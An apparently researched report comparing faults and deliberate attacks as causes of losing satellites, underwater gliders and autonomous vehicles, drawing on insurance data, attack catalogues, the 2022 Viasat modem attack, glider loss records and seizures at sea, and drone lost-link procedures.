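Insurers have a financial reason to find out why satellites fail. In *Spacecraft anomalies and insurance losses*, Todd (2025) analysed losses from 2004 to 2023, mostly of large satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. He works for the company that sells the database he used. Power systems accounted for 31 percent of the losses, with solar arrays at 22 percent, batteries at 4 percent and other power equipment at 5 percent. The solar array figure represents 18 losses, which implies a total of about 80, so the smaller percentages represent only a few satellites.

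| Underlying cause | Share of insured losses in orbit |
|---|---|
| Design or quality control, which analysts could not separate | 44% |
| Design error | 13% |
| Quality control | 12% |
| Damage during launch or separation | 7% |
| Gradual damage from the Sun | 4% |
| Debris | 1% |

None of these causes is an attack, but insurance records are poor evidence about attacks. Satellite policies commonly exclude losses from war, anti-satellite weapons and radio interference, so an owner who suspected an attack might be unable to claim. Underwriters also stop covering a part once they know it is defective across a whole model of satellite, so later failures of that part are missing from the claims.

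Solar storms sometimes triggered insured losses but were not the underlying cause of any. Todd's best-known example is Intelsat 29e, an uninsured satellite that exploded in 2019. A solar-induced electrical discharge reached wiring that ran outside the satellite's protective shielding and near a propellant line. Todd considers the wiring's placement the main cause.

A simple mistake can also cause a power system to fail. Skipper, a satellite of the 1990s, failed because somebody had connected its solar panels backwards (Lao and Wade, 2024, *Survey of Electrical Power Subsystem On-Orbit Anomalies*). A NASA study from the 1970s found that many failures occurred early in a mission. It covered 57 spacecraft and 449 malfunctions, of which 248 were failures. Spacecraft averaged 5 failures over their lives in orbit, 1.7 of them in the first month. They had averaged 12 failures each in ground tests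 before launch, so engineers removed many faults that would otherwise have flown.

Insurers also have a standard way to calculate a partial loss: they multiply the share of working life that remains by the share of capacity that remains, and subtract the result from one. A satellite that keeps three-quarters of its capacity for half its planned life has lost 62.5 percent of its capability. The average insured loss in Todd's data was 77.7 percent, but nobody has comparable figures for attacks.

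### What attackers have hit

*Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data* (Ear, Castanon Remy and colleagues, 2025) catalogs 108 attacks found in public sources, the earliest from 1977. The researchers started with 337 reports, many of which were not about attacks. One report listed 672 incidents in which radiation had probably flipped a bit in a spacecraft's memory.

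They scored each attack's effect on four parts of a space system from 0 to 1. Scores up to 0.3 mean a superficial effect, scores of 0.8 or more mean permanent damage, and scores in between mean a temporary effect. The table shows how many attacks reached the reported thresholds. The threshold for spacecraft is higher than the others, and one attack can appear in several columns. They also scored radio links, where 66 attacks reached 0.3.

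| Type of attack | Total | Spacecraft (0.7 or more) | Ground segment (0.4 or more) | Users (0.4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 41 | 12 | 11 | 36 |
| Corrupting or intercepting data | 26 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Hijacking a signal | 15 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Denial of service | 9 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Spoofing | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Seizing control | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Eavesdropping | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High-powered laser | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
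| All | 108 | 19 | 63 | 53 |

Only three of the 108 attacks gave an outsider control of a spacecraft, according to this classification. Twelve of the 19 attacks with a large effect on spacecraft were jamming, whose effects normally end when the jammer stops. The most common attack on the ground segment was the theft or corruption of data. Twenty-three of the 108 attacks involved tricking people, for instance with fraudulent emails.

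The study is also known for a much larger number, 6,206, which is the total number of possible versions of 108 attacks. Every public description left out part of what the attacker must have done. The researchers split each description into its known steps, two on average, and worked backwards to add missing ones. They then listed the techniques that could have accomplished each missing step and counted the possible combinations. For the alleged attack on RoSat, the satellite whose X-ray sensor burned out in 1998, they added five steps with 2, 3, 4, 6 and 3 possible techniques, which multiply to 432 possible versions of one event. The total is therefore large because the public knows so little about how the attacks were carried out.

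Ear and colleagues also estimated how likely each version was, but these estimates cannot serve as an attacker's chance of success in the yearly-harm equation. They gave each version the likelihood of its least likely step. For a 2019 attack on a NASA network, the steps had likelihoods of 0.22, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.25, so they gave that version 0.05. If the steps were independent, the chance that all four succeed would be about 0.00025, two hundred times lower. They acknowledge that the underlying scores are subjective.

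Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, reports a much higher count. She found 407 cyber operations in that year by searching hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. The "space sector" includes companies and agencies as well as their spacecraft, and an operation against a company's website may not affect a satellite, so the total alone is not evidence that intruders are reaching spacecraft more often. Her method is also likely to find attackers who advertise their work or sell stolen data, and to miss a government that keeps its access secret.

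### Viasat in 2022

The most damaging publicly known attack on a satellite service hit equipment on the ground and left the satellite unharmed. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, intruders disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to KA-SAT, a communications satellite owned by the American company Viasat. They entered the ground network through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part that managed the modems. From there they sent many modems at once legitimate management commands that overwrote essential data in their memory.

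Thousands of customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. Viasat said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised the satellite. It sent distributors nearly 30,000 replacement modems. In May 2022, the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

In Germany, the outage cut off remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 Enercon wind turbines, which kept generating electricity in automatic mode. They could run safely without their operators for a time, and engineers could visit them to replace the modems, which nobody can do for a distant probe.

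Neither a count of lost spacecraft nor a count of attacks would reflect the harm done by the attack on Viasat. It destroyed no spacecraft and would count as one attack, the same as an hour of jamming. But it caused a common-mode failure of thousands of devices that shared one management network, which shows how a hazard that rarely destroys spacecraft can still do serious harm.

### Two ratios from the same records

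The ratio of attacks to failures changes by a factor of about 1,700 depending on which counts are compared. Poirier found 407 operations in 2025, and Jacklin found 12 complete failures among the small satellites launched in 2016, so attacks seem about 34 times as common as failures. But Jacklin found 151 complete failures over the whole period he studied, while Ear and colleagues found three seizures of control over almost half a century, so failures seem about 50 times as common as attacks.

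Both ratios are meaningless because they compare different events, in different years, affecting different populations. Jacklin's table has no counterpart to an operation against a company's email server, and it omits brief faults that operators repaired. The yearly-harm equations need the same unit on both sides, such as permanent losses per spacecraft-year. Calculating that rate also requires the number of spacecraft that suffered neither an attack nor a failure, which a list of incidents does not include.

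Some failure studies have the same limitation. *A Study of On-Orbit Spacecraft Failures* (Tafazoli, 2007) examined 156 failures on 129 spacecraft over 25 years in which more than 4,000 went into space. Tafazoli gathered cases to learn how spacecraft fail and did not try to estimate how often they do, so dividing 129 by 4,000, which gives about 3 percent, does not produce a failure rate.

More than 2,000 satellites of all sizes reached orbit from 2000 to 2016, and nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder permanently disabled any of them. By the rule of three, the share lost that way was probably below 0.15 percent. This rough estimate assumes that the satellites were independent and that their owners would have recognised and reported every such loss, though the second assumption is doubtful. The lowest failure rate given above, 1.98 percent, is 13 times that limit. The public record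 therefore strongly suggests that faults end more satellite missions around Earth than intruders do, but it does not show which hazard does more harm.

### RoSat, Skynet, Landsat-7 and Terra

Few reports describe an outsider commanding a satellite, so a few old cases are especially important. Ear and colleagues gave the highest possible score for spacecraft damage to RoSat, the most serious entry in their dataset but also one of the most doubtful. They rated the other two seizures of control as temporary.

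RoSat's main star tracker failed in April 1998, after which controllers steered the satellite with a substitute. In September it turned too close to the Sun, which ruined its X-ray sensor. *BusinessWeek* reported ten years later that a NASA investigator had linked the accident to an intrusion at the agency's Goddard Space Flight Center. Ear and colleagues note that a scientist on the project rejected this link in an interview. In *Guardians of the Galaxy*, the report of a 2025 seminar on space security, Abbasi, Falco and colleagues attribute the damage to a wrong software configuration in the system that controlled the satellite's orientation.

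Ear and colleagues say RoSat was controlled from Goddard, but a German centre at Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich, sent the satellite its commands. An intruder at Goddard would have needed a way into the German system, or a way to corrupt something Goddard supplied to it. The timing is also weak evidence, because if intruders were active in NASA's networks in half of all weeks, half of all malfunctions would coincide with an intrusion by chance. The simpler explanation is that the satellite was failing and its controllers were improvising to steer it, although no public evidence rules out an attack.

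The Skynet story has even less support. In February 1999 British newspapers reported that hackers had taken over one of the country's Skynet military communications satellites, changed its course and demanded a ransom. The Ministry of Defence denied it, and no technical evidence has appeared since. The denial hardly helps to decide whether the story was true, because a ministry would be expected to deny a real attack too. The story should not count as an attack merely because nobody can disprove it.

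The best-documented case involves two American Earth-observation satellites, Landsat-7 and Terra. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described four episodes in its 2011 annual report.

| Date | Satellite | Interference | Commission's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes or more | Discovered only after the episode of July 2008 |
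| June 2008 | Terra | 2 minutes or more | Every step needed for command completed, no commands sent |
| July 2008 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes or more | Steps needed for command not completed |
| October 2008 | Terra | 9 minutes or more | Every step needed for command completed, no commands sent |

The commission claimed that somebody had been in a position to command Terra but had not done so. Later accounts often overstate this, saying that hackers took control of both satellites. NASA confirmed two suspicious events involving Terra but said that nobody had successfully commanded the satellite or taken data from it. The commission mentioned China because the methods resembled those in Chinese military writings, but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence of who was responsible. China denied involvement.

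A draft that reached the press before publication suggested that the intruders might have used the internet connection of a ground station in Svalbard, Norway. The company that ran the station said it had found no sign of an intrusion. If the commission was right about Terra, an outsider overcame the hardest obstacles to an attack at least twice but did no harm. These episodes are therefore evidence about attackers' ability and restraint, but they don't count as losses. Operators may also have missed other episodes, since nobody noticed the first one involving Landsat-7 for nine months.

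### Telling a fault from an attack

Investigators usually begin by comparing the control centre's log with the number of commands the spacecraft reports having accepted. An extra command suggests that somebody else sent it by radio. If the numbers match, an intruder may still have used the control centre's own system, so investigators must also compare the log with the operators' plans and with records of who was logged in. Lunar Trailblazer's team had removed the count of accepted commands, so they could not have compared it with the log.

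Telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends about its condition, can show the order in which things went wrong. A power fault is more likely if a battery cools for several days before the computer restarts than if a healthy spacecraft suddenly turns away from the Sun. Engineers can also compare the timing of a failure with solar storms, passages through radiation belts and periods in the Earth's shadow, all of which can cause faults.

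Finally, engineers can replay the recorded commands and conditions on a ground twin, a copy of the spacecraft's computer and software. If the twin fails in the same way, a fault is enough to explain the loss, although an attacker could have known about the fault and triggered it deliberately. If the twin does not fail, that does not point to an attack, because many faults depend on a worn part or a radiation strike that the replay does not reproduce.

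One piece of data can greatly change the estimated chance that an anomaly is an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 100 unexplained anomalies is an attack. The command counter shows an extra command in 80 percent of attacks but also in 1 percent of faults, because radiation can corrupt the counter. Among 10,000 anomalies, 80 attacks and 99 faults would then show an extra command, so finding one raises the chance of an attack from 1 percent to 45 percent. If a monitoring station had also recorded an unexplained transmission, and such a recording were independently 20 times as likely in an attack as in a fault, the chance would rise to 94 percent.

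Without a command count or a recording, the chance of an attack stays at 1 percent, so investigators will reasonably classify the case as a fault. But if they classify every such case this way, they will miss all the attacks, which make up about 1 in 100 of these cases.

Many failures remain unexplained because the spacecraft sent back too little telemetry. NASA investigated three failures of gyroscope units in its STEREO mission, which sent two spacecraft to observe the Sun. It traced the first, in 2007, to contamination that shorted a connector. For the second, in January 2014, the data showed that one gyroscope had failed but not why. Data on the third, that October, were so sparse that NASA could say only that it might have resembled the first. A reset followed, and NASA lost contact with the spacecraft soon afterwards. Nothing suggests an attack, but the case shows that little evidence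 may survive even when the owner is willing to discuss the problem.

Fault protection can destroy evidence of what caused a fault. Many spacecraft perform an important calculation three times and accept the majority result. This corrects an error whether radiation or an intruder caused it, and often leaves no record of which. Restarting the computer returns it to a known state but erases temporary memory, including any evidence stored there. Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this ambiguity by acting during a solar storm, when operators expect faults.

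Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, shows that an attack can look like ordinary wear. The centrifuges normally spun at about 1,064 hertz. Stuxnet occasionally drove them as high as 1,410 hertz, or slowed them sharply, for periods too short to break them at once. The damage accumulated, and the operators had no obvious reason to suspect sabotage. The owners of a distant probe cannot remove and inspect a worn part, as Iranian engineers could with a broken centrifuge.

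### Which way the records lean

Secrecy affects the records of both failures and cyberattacks. Military organisations and large commercial operators often keep quiet about failures, which makes faults look rarer than they are. They have at least as much reason to hide an intrusion, because disclosing it may help the next attacker as well as embarrass them. Todd reports that some insurers suspect governments and organisations of blaming hardware failures on meteor strikes. If the insurers are right, owners sometimes report whichever cause suits them best.

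Minor attacks probably receive too much attention relative to serious ones. Jamming affects many users, who notice and complain, and activists publicise the websites they disable. A skilled intruder who gains access to a control system and waits leaves nothing to report. False reports, by contrast, inflate the number of attacks, as the Skynet story does if it appears in a list of real ones. Ear and colleagues' dataset also includes a non-hostile experiment from 2012, in which University of Texas researchers made a small helicopter dive by spoofing its satellite navigation.

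The same dataset shows attacks becoming more sophisticated over time, but part of this trend may arise because recent attacks tend to be described more fully. An attack scores higher if the evidence indicates that the intruder evaded defences or kept access after a restart, and a two-line report from the 1980s is unlikely to mention either.

Hidden attacks could change the comparison if there were enough of them. The earlier upper limit of 0.15 percent for satellites lost to intruders holds only if owners recognised and reported every case. If they recognised and reported only one in ten, the limit would be 1.5 percent, close to the 1.98 percent failure rate that Norris and colleagues found. At one in 20, it would be 3 percent, and the absence of confirmed cases could no longer show that faults were more common in that group. These limits are the highest rates consistent with the record,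 not estimates of the likely rate.

The causes for which Todd gives percentages account for 81 percent of insured losses. Even if hidden attacks had caused all the rest, faults would have been more than four times as common. Analysts assigned 44 percent to design or quality control by ruling out other explanations, so well-hidden attacks might have been counted there too. But for attacks to account for all of that share, intruders would have had to disable dozens of commercial satellites over 20 years without one case becoming public. Ordinary wear is also enough to explain the third of solar-array losses that involved the mechanism that turns the panels.

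Hidden attacks are therefore unlikely to change which hazard is more common for satellites in general. They matter more for spacecraft that a government has a strong reason to sabotage, which are often military ones whose failures nobody reports.

### The missing data

Forty specialists from 11 countries discussed these gaps in March 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In their report, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that nobody has a trustworthy, shareable dataset of attacks on realistic space missions. Export controls, confidential designs and contracts prevent owners from sharing their data. Ordinary computer laboratories cannot produce substitute data because they do not reproduce the radio effects, delays and operating modes of a real mission.

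A useful dataset would match a description of the spacecraft and its software with records of the same system in normal operation and under attack. Without the record of normal operation, an intrusion detection program may raise an alarm whenever the spacecraft passes through a radiation belt. The participants therefore want test facilities that combine simulations with real flight computers and radios and cover the whole chain from control centre to spacecraft. They also want detection programs tested separately on natural disturbances and on attacks, so that owners can see what causes false alarms.

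Better onboard records would help with real cases. The report recommends a log that software can add to but not erase, and that survives a restart into safe mode. Each time the spacecraft corrects its memory, it should record what it changed. A distant probe could send the log in small pieces over many contact sessions. The log would take up memory and antenna time that scientists want for their own data, and it would compete with repairs during an emergency, when the radio is slowest.

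HoneySat, a project described at Dagstuhl, is a decoy that imitates a small satellite and its control system, so anyone who tries to command it is either an intruder or there by mistake. In a survey of people who operate small satellites, 71.4 percent agreed that it was realistic. Its developers left it on the internet for several months and recorded real attackers interacting with it. Because they know how long the decoy was exposed, they can calculate a rate of attempts, which can't be done from a list of news reports. The rate would apply mainly to small satellites with control systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. A government with its own deep-space antenna would have little reason to try the decoy.

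## What happens to underwater vehicles, which work out of contact by design?

Some owners of underwater research vehicles have published counts of all their missions, including the uneventful ones, so analysts can calculate how often the vehicles disappear. The vehicles lose radio contact on every dive, so their designers plan for it.

### Sound instead of radio

Seawater blocks radio because its dissolved salt makes it conduct electricity. A radio wave drives currents in the water, which turn the wave's energy into heat. At about 1.6 gigahertz, the frequency of the Iridium satellites that many vehicles use, a signal loses roughly 80 percent of its power every centimetre. Lower frequencies reach deeper, but transmitting them requires an antenna far too large for a small vehicle.

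Sound travels much farther through water than radio does, but at only about 1,500 metres a second. An acoustic modem, which sends data as sound, can carry between a few tens and a few thousand bits a second over several kilometres. Higher pitches carry more data but fade sooner, and echoes from the surface and the seabed blur the signal. A message to a vehicle 100 kilometres away would take 67 seconds, if it arrived at all, which is long enough for a radio signal in space to travel 20 million kilometres.

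Most underwater vehicles have to surface to communicate, as Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014) explain in *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems*. Underwater gliders do this routinely. A glider moves without a propeller: it pumps oil in and out of a bladder to change its buoyancy, and its wings carry it forward as it sinks and rises. *Spray Underwater Glider Operations* (Rudnick, Davis and Sherman, 2016) describes a typical dive to 1,000 metres and back, which takes six hours and covers 6 kilometres. The glider then sends its data by satellite and collects new commands.

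A vehicle under an ice shelf, the floating edge of a glacier, cannot surface until it comes back out. In 2022 the University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres in 27 days beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. A glider's operators learn within hours that it has missed a call, but help may never reach a vehicle that stops under an ice shelf.

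### Drop the weight and float

In open water, an underwater vehicle usually responds to a serious fault by aborting its mission and floating to the surface. The onboard computer checks for leaks, low battery voltage, excessive depth and a mission that has run too long. If it detects one, it releases a weight, and the vehicle rises even if its motor has failed. At the surface, a beacon transmits the vehicle's position.

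A log from MBARI (2025), an ocean research institute in California, records part of this sequence, possibly during a test on land. After repeated water alarms from the bow, the computer activated a burn wire, which breaks to release the weight. About a second later, it detected that the weight was gone.

Like a spacecraft's safe mode, this response works without a diagnosis, but the vehicle must be light enough to rise and have a clear path up. Autosub2, a seven-metre British vehicle, ploughed into soft mud during a trial because of a faulty altimeter. The National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose* explains that so much sediment collected in the vehicle's nose that it could not surface even after dropping its weight.

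Some ships can also send an abort command by sound, but this works only if the vehicle is intact enough to respond. The research vehicle Nereus broke up almost 10 kilometres down in 2014. According to a log of its loss from UNOLS, an association of American oceanographic institutions, the team sent abort codes many times and received no response.

Under ice, dropping the weight can trap the vehicle. It rises until it presses against the ice, where its radio cannot reach a satellite, and it may then be too buoyant to swim out. Designers can instead program it to stop and wait. In 1996 the Canadian vehicle Theseus failed to find an acoustic beacon on the return leg of a 350-kilometre round trip under Arctic sea ice. Marine Technology Magazine (2016) describes how it parked under the ice until its operators instructed it to return to its launch hole.

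Theseus could wait because people on the ice could reach it with an acoustic signal. A ship can also break through sea ice to reach a vehicle, but not through an ice shelf hundreds of metres thick. In January 2019 an expedition in the Weddell Sea lost the vehicle AUV 9 beneath ice 6 to 10 metres thick. The expedition's ship broke through, and the crew used a remotely operated vehicle to catch AUV 9 as it began to sink, according to Aalto University.

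Slocum gliders surface and call if they have had no contact for a set time, a rule similar to a spacecraft's command-loss timer. Seagliders, a rival make, had no such rule in February 2012, when the University of East Anglia lost one named Beluga near Antarctica. Drifting sea ice was approaching, so the pilot told Beluga to end every second dive 5 metres below the surface. The same set of commands made it call only after every second dive.

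Each setting was sensible, but Beluga applied both to the even-numbered dives. It therefore tried to call whenever it was underwater and stayed silent whenever it surfaced. If it had received the commands one dive later, it would probably have called from the surface, and its pilot could have corrected the mistake. The inquiry considered this cause certain because the commands were recorded ashore.

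### Autosub2 and Ran

Autosub2 completed its first mission under the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica on 13 February 2005. According to the British Oceanographic Data Centre, it left on its next mission, number 383, on 16 February and did not come back. The National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action* recounts that the vehicle's beacon showed the team exactly where it was, but they had no way to reach it.

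Fazackerley (2005) reported in *'The ice pack may shut the door in our face'* that Autosub2, a £1.5 million vehicle, had got into trouble and tried to float up through 200 metres of ice. The board of inquiry later considered an abort command and a loss of power equally likely causes (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). If the cause was an abort command, a response meant to save the vehicle in open water stranded it under the ice.

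Nobody could examine the vehicle, so the board estimated the likelihood of each possible root cause. It gave 52 percent to a fault from manufacture or assembly, 25 percent to maintenance, 14 percent to design, 7 percent to operations and 1 percent to external factors. These percentages are the investigators' judgement about one loss, not measurements of how often each cause occurs.

Even less is known about the loss of Ran, which disappeared under the Dotson Ice Shelf in late January 2024. It was on the last planned mission of the cruise and did not appear at its meeting point. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration reports that acoustic, helicopter and drone searches found nothing. *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024) quotes Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, as saying Ran had been on about ten expeditions in five years.

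Ran may have lost power, leaked, collided with something or navigated wrongly, and no public evidence favours any of these explanations. Interference is very unlikely, because an outsider would have needed a vehicle that could find Ran under the ice, or a way to tamper with it beforehand. The University of Gothenburg ordered a replacement for delivery in the winter of 2026/27, according to its *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*.

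### From fault logs to a chance of loss

Strutt's inquiry criticised Autosub2's designers for having no formal procedure for assessing technical risk. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, developed one for its successor, Autosub3. The vehicle had 63 recorded faults and incidents but had never been lost, so they could not calculate a loss rate from its history. They instead asked eight experts to estimate the chance that each fault would cause the vehicle's loss.

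Whether a fault causes the loss of a vehicle depends on where it happens. If a motor fails in open water, the vehicle can float and wait for a ship, but if it fails under an ice shelf, the vehicle may be lost. The experts therefore had to consider the environment when judging each fault.

To turn these judgements into a chance of survival over distance, the team adapted the Kaplan-Meier estimator, the method that Castet and Saleh used for satellites. In simplified form:

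*Chance of surviving to distance x = product of (1 − p/n) over all faults recorded up to x*

Here p is the experts' probability that the fault would cause a loss, and n is the number of past missions that reached the point where the fault occurred. Suppose a vehicle has had two faults. The first occurred at 12 kilometres, which 20 missions reached, and the experts give it a 10 percent chance of causing a loss. The second occurred at 40 kilometres, which only eight missions reached, and they give it a 40 percent chance. The factors are 0.995 and 0.95, so the chance of surviving beyond 40 kilometres is about 94.5 percent. The second fault lowers the estimate more, partly because few missions went that far without trouble.

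Much of the risk for propeller-driven vehicles such as Autosub3 comes in the first tens of kilometres. A crew can therefore watch the vehicle in open water for that distance and send it under the ice only if it is working properly.

Autosub3 returned from all six missions it made under Pine Island Glacier in 2009, after travelling about 500 kilometres. This only weakly supports the estimates, because a vehicle with a 39 percent chance of loss per mission would still survive six in a row 5 percent of the time. *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations* (Loh, Brito and colleagues, 2023) argues that such models focus too much on technical faults and should include organisational, human and external influences.

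*On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Griffiths, Millard and colleagues, 2001) reports that failures rarely involved the vehicle's autonomy and that most were typical of any complicated electrical and mechanical equipment used at sea. However, a fault log does not help to estimate the chance of seizure, because a vehicle may be working perfectly when somebody takes it.

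### How often gliders disappear

Gliders have a long enough record for analysts to count actual losses. For *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (2014), Brito, Smeed and Griffiths collected reports from 12 European laboratories that had bought their gliders from manufacturers. Rudnick and colleagues replied with the record of the Spray gliders, which they had developed themselves.

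| | European laboratories, 2008–2012 | Spray gliders, from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 205 | 297 |
| Total time at sea | 15.8 years | 77 years |
| Gliders lost | 10 | 9 |
| Losses per year at sea | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Chance of avoiding serious trouble | about 50% over 90 days (deep gliders) | 83% over 100 days |

The European gliders disappeared about five times as often per year at sea as the Spray gliders. Part of the difference comes from experience. The Spray team could redesign parts that failed, and its loss rate fell to 0.08 a year after October 2011. The team also worked mostly near land, where small boats could fetch a glider in trouble. Five of the ten European losses happened in Arctic or Antarctic waters, where emergency recovery was much harder.

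The figures for serious trouble are harder to compare. The European figure covers missions that technical faults cut short, while the Spray figure covers faults and damage that affected the glider's flight, including some that did not end the mission early. The Spray figure also leaves out missions shorter than five days, 28 of which had early problems.

Leaks caused 15 of the 63 early endings in the European sample, and 14 of these were on Slocum gliders. Brito and colleagues suggest that users disturbed the rubber seals on Slocums by opening them more often. The failure rate stayed nearly constant after the first days at sea, so close monitoring at the start protects a new glider less than it protects a vehicle like Autosub3.

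The researchers suspected communication failures in three of the ten European losses, flat batteries in two, a wrong command in one (Beluga) and a collision with a ship in one. They had no explanation for the other three. They attributed none of the losses to capture, but the survey's list of 15 causes did not include theft or seizure, so an operator who suspected either would have had to choose "other".

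One of the suspected communication failures involved Altair, a Seaglider that Britain's National Oceanography Centre sent to study an underwater eruption in the Canary Islands in October 2011. It lost contact a day after launch. Its modem and antenna had already needed replacing. The investigators considered modem failure the most likely cause, but gave it a probability of only 46 percent.

Newer loss rates are hard to find. Griffiths, Brito and colleagues observe in *Reliability of Two REMUS-100 AUVs Based on Fault Log Analysis* that owners of commercial underwater vehicles have shared few detailed fault histories. *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes between work in open water, under ice, near the coast and in the deep sea. A single loss rate for all four environments would hide differences as large as the one between California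 and Antarctica.

### Seizures at sea

On 15 December 2016 the American survey ship *Bowditch* was retrieving two gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the *Bowditch* launched a small boat and took one of them. The American crew radioed a demand for its return, but the Chinese ship left with the glider. China said it had removed an unidentified object to protect shipping, and returned the glider on 20 December. The US Defense Department valued the glider at about $150,000.

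The owner's crew were watching from nearby, so the contact gap was almost zero. They still could not send the glider a command that would have saved it, and they were unwilling or unable to take it back by force. The chance of recovering a seized vehicle therefore depends much more on diplomacy and on who has ships nearby than on how quickly the operators learn of the seizure.

Vehicles that stay on the surface are always exposed. In August 2022, an Iranian ship took an American Saildrone, an uncrewed sailing vessel, in tow in the Persian Gulf and released it when US forces approached. A few days later, an Iranian warship took two more from the Red Sea and returned them the next day, with their cameras missing, according to the US Navy. Earlier, in January 2018, Yemen's Houthi movement released video of a captured American underwater vehicle, a REMUS 600, but it is not publicly known whether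 it was working when they found it.

Fishing crews also bring in underwater vehicles. An Indonesian fisherman found a glider near Selayar Island in December 2020, and analysts identified it as a Chinese Sea Wing. Filipino fishermen found another suspected Chinese vehicle off Masbate at the end of 2024. Authorities in China's Jiangsu province have rewarded crews for handing in foreign devices, which gives other crews a reason to look for them.

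Under the definitions used here, a crew that deliberately takes a working glider commits an external attack, whatever its motive. A glider accidentally snagged by a net is a case of loss of operational control. One Spray glider lost its whole tail fin, and marks on the vehicle suggested fishing gear was the cause. It could no longer steer, but it kept diving and reporting until a research ship picked it up after 375 days at sea.

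A boat crew can also pick up a glider that has already failed. In 2008 a leak destroyed the communication systems of Willy, a Spanish Slocum glider launched north of Mallorca, and it was found on a beach in Corsica almost four months later. If a fisherman had taken it home instead, it might have been listed as captured, even though a fault had caused the loss.

Rutgers University's *Redwing recovery* describes a more recent case, in which the glider Redwing, launched in October 2025 to attempt a trip around the world, was unexpectedly damaged at sea. According to GOOS's *Redwing recovery*, the crew of a sailing research vessel found it with the help of satellite data and drift forecasts and recovered it on 19 May 2026. Anyone else who found it first could have taken it.

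### Where in the mission losses happen

These cases suggest that faults are the dominant hazard while a vehicle is hidden and that capture becomes important when it surfaces.

| Stage | Faults and accidents | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the mission | Assembly mistakes appear, but the owner's ship is often nearby | Few chances while the owner is present |
| Under water or ice | Autosub2 and Ran | No publicly confirmed loss |
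| Surfacing to report | Failed calls and ship collisions | Passing boats can take the vehicle |
| Drifting after a fault | Willy and Redwing | Anyone who finds it can keep it |
| Recovery | The vehicle may miss its meeting point | Seizure of the US Navy glider |

The evidence for the first half of the hypothesis is strong. A submerged glider is hard to find, and a vehicle under an ice shelf is nearly impossible to reach. Intrusion is an exception, because a harmful command planted during one surfacing can take effect on the next dive. Spray pilots send commands through a web-based interface, so an intruder with access to it could deliberately repeat the mistake that silenced Beluga. No such attack on a glider is publicly known.

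The second half is harder to test. If none of the nine Spray losses was a capture, the capture rate is below about 0.04 per year at sea by the rule of three, or a third of the overall loss rate. Faults and accidents would therefore be more frequent than captures for that fleet over the whole mission.

The comparison changes if it covers only the time at the surface. Suppose a glider spends 15 minutes of every six hours there, about 4 percent of its time, and faults are equally likely at any moment. Faults at the surface would then cause 0.005 losses per year at sea, or one every 200 years. Ruling out a higher rate of capture with 95 percent confidence would take 600 years at sea without a capture, and the Spray fleet had 77 years.

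Accidents happen at the surface too. Besides the European glider that was probably lost in a collision with a ship, the French research agency CNRS reported three collisions that ended missions early, although its gliders did not lose contact. For research gliders in friendly waters, accidental collisions with ships may be a greater danger than deliberate seizure.

Military gliders in disputed waters are different because a rival has a reason to follow them, and a seizure can reveal equipment or data as well as deprive the owner of the vehicle. If a seizure did ten times as much harm as an ordinary loss and faults occurred at the Spray rate of 0.12 a year, capture would become the dominant hazard once seizures exceeded one in about 83 years at sea. Navies don't publish enough about their fleets to show whether seizures are that common.

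A navy worried about capture could have its gliders surface once a day instead of every six hours. That would cut their time at the surface by three-quarters if each surfacing lasted as long as before. But the operators might learn of a fault a day late, and a glider with a slow leak would have fewer chances to report it before sinking.

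## What changes when an enemy cuts the link?

An underwater glider loses radio contact whenever it dives, on a schedule its owner sets, but an enemy who jams a military drone chooses when and where it loses contact. The enemy may also know what the drone will do next, because most drones follow a fixed procedure when they lose their control link.

### What a drone does without its pilot

The control station sends the drone short messages several times a second, and the drone's software measures the time since the last valid one. If that time exceeds a limit, often a few seconds, the software treats the link as lost. With too short a limit, the drone starts its lost-link procedure every time a hill briefly blocks the signal, but with too long a limit, it keeps following its last order with nobody in control.

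The drone usually circles or holds its course for a while in case the link returns. It may then climb, because its radio signals travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth blocks them. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the drone's height in metres, so over flat ground a drone at 100 metres can reach an antenna 41 kilometres away, and a drone at 400 metres can reach one 82 kilometres away. Climbing helps if a hill blocked the signal, but it can make jamming worse by exposing the drone to more distant jammers.

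If the link stays down, the drone flies a stored route to a stored point. Some drones land there by themselves. Others circle until a nearby crew takes over by direct radio.

Flying home and landing both depend on position data, which most drones get from satellite navigation. Without it, a small quadcopter can stay level but cannot detect that the wind is moving it. In a wind of 10 metres a second, it could drift 3 kilometres in five minutes. The return flight also requires enough fuel, a route clear of hills and a correct home point. Even without enemy interference, an operator can lose a drone by moving the control station and forgetting to update the home point.

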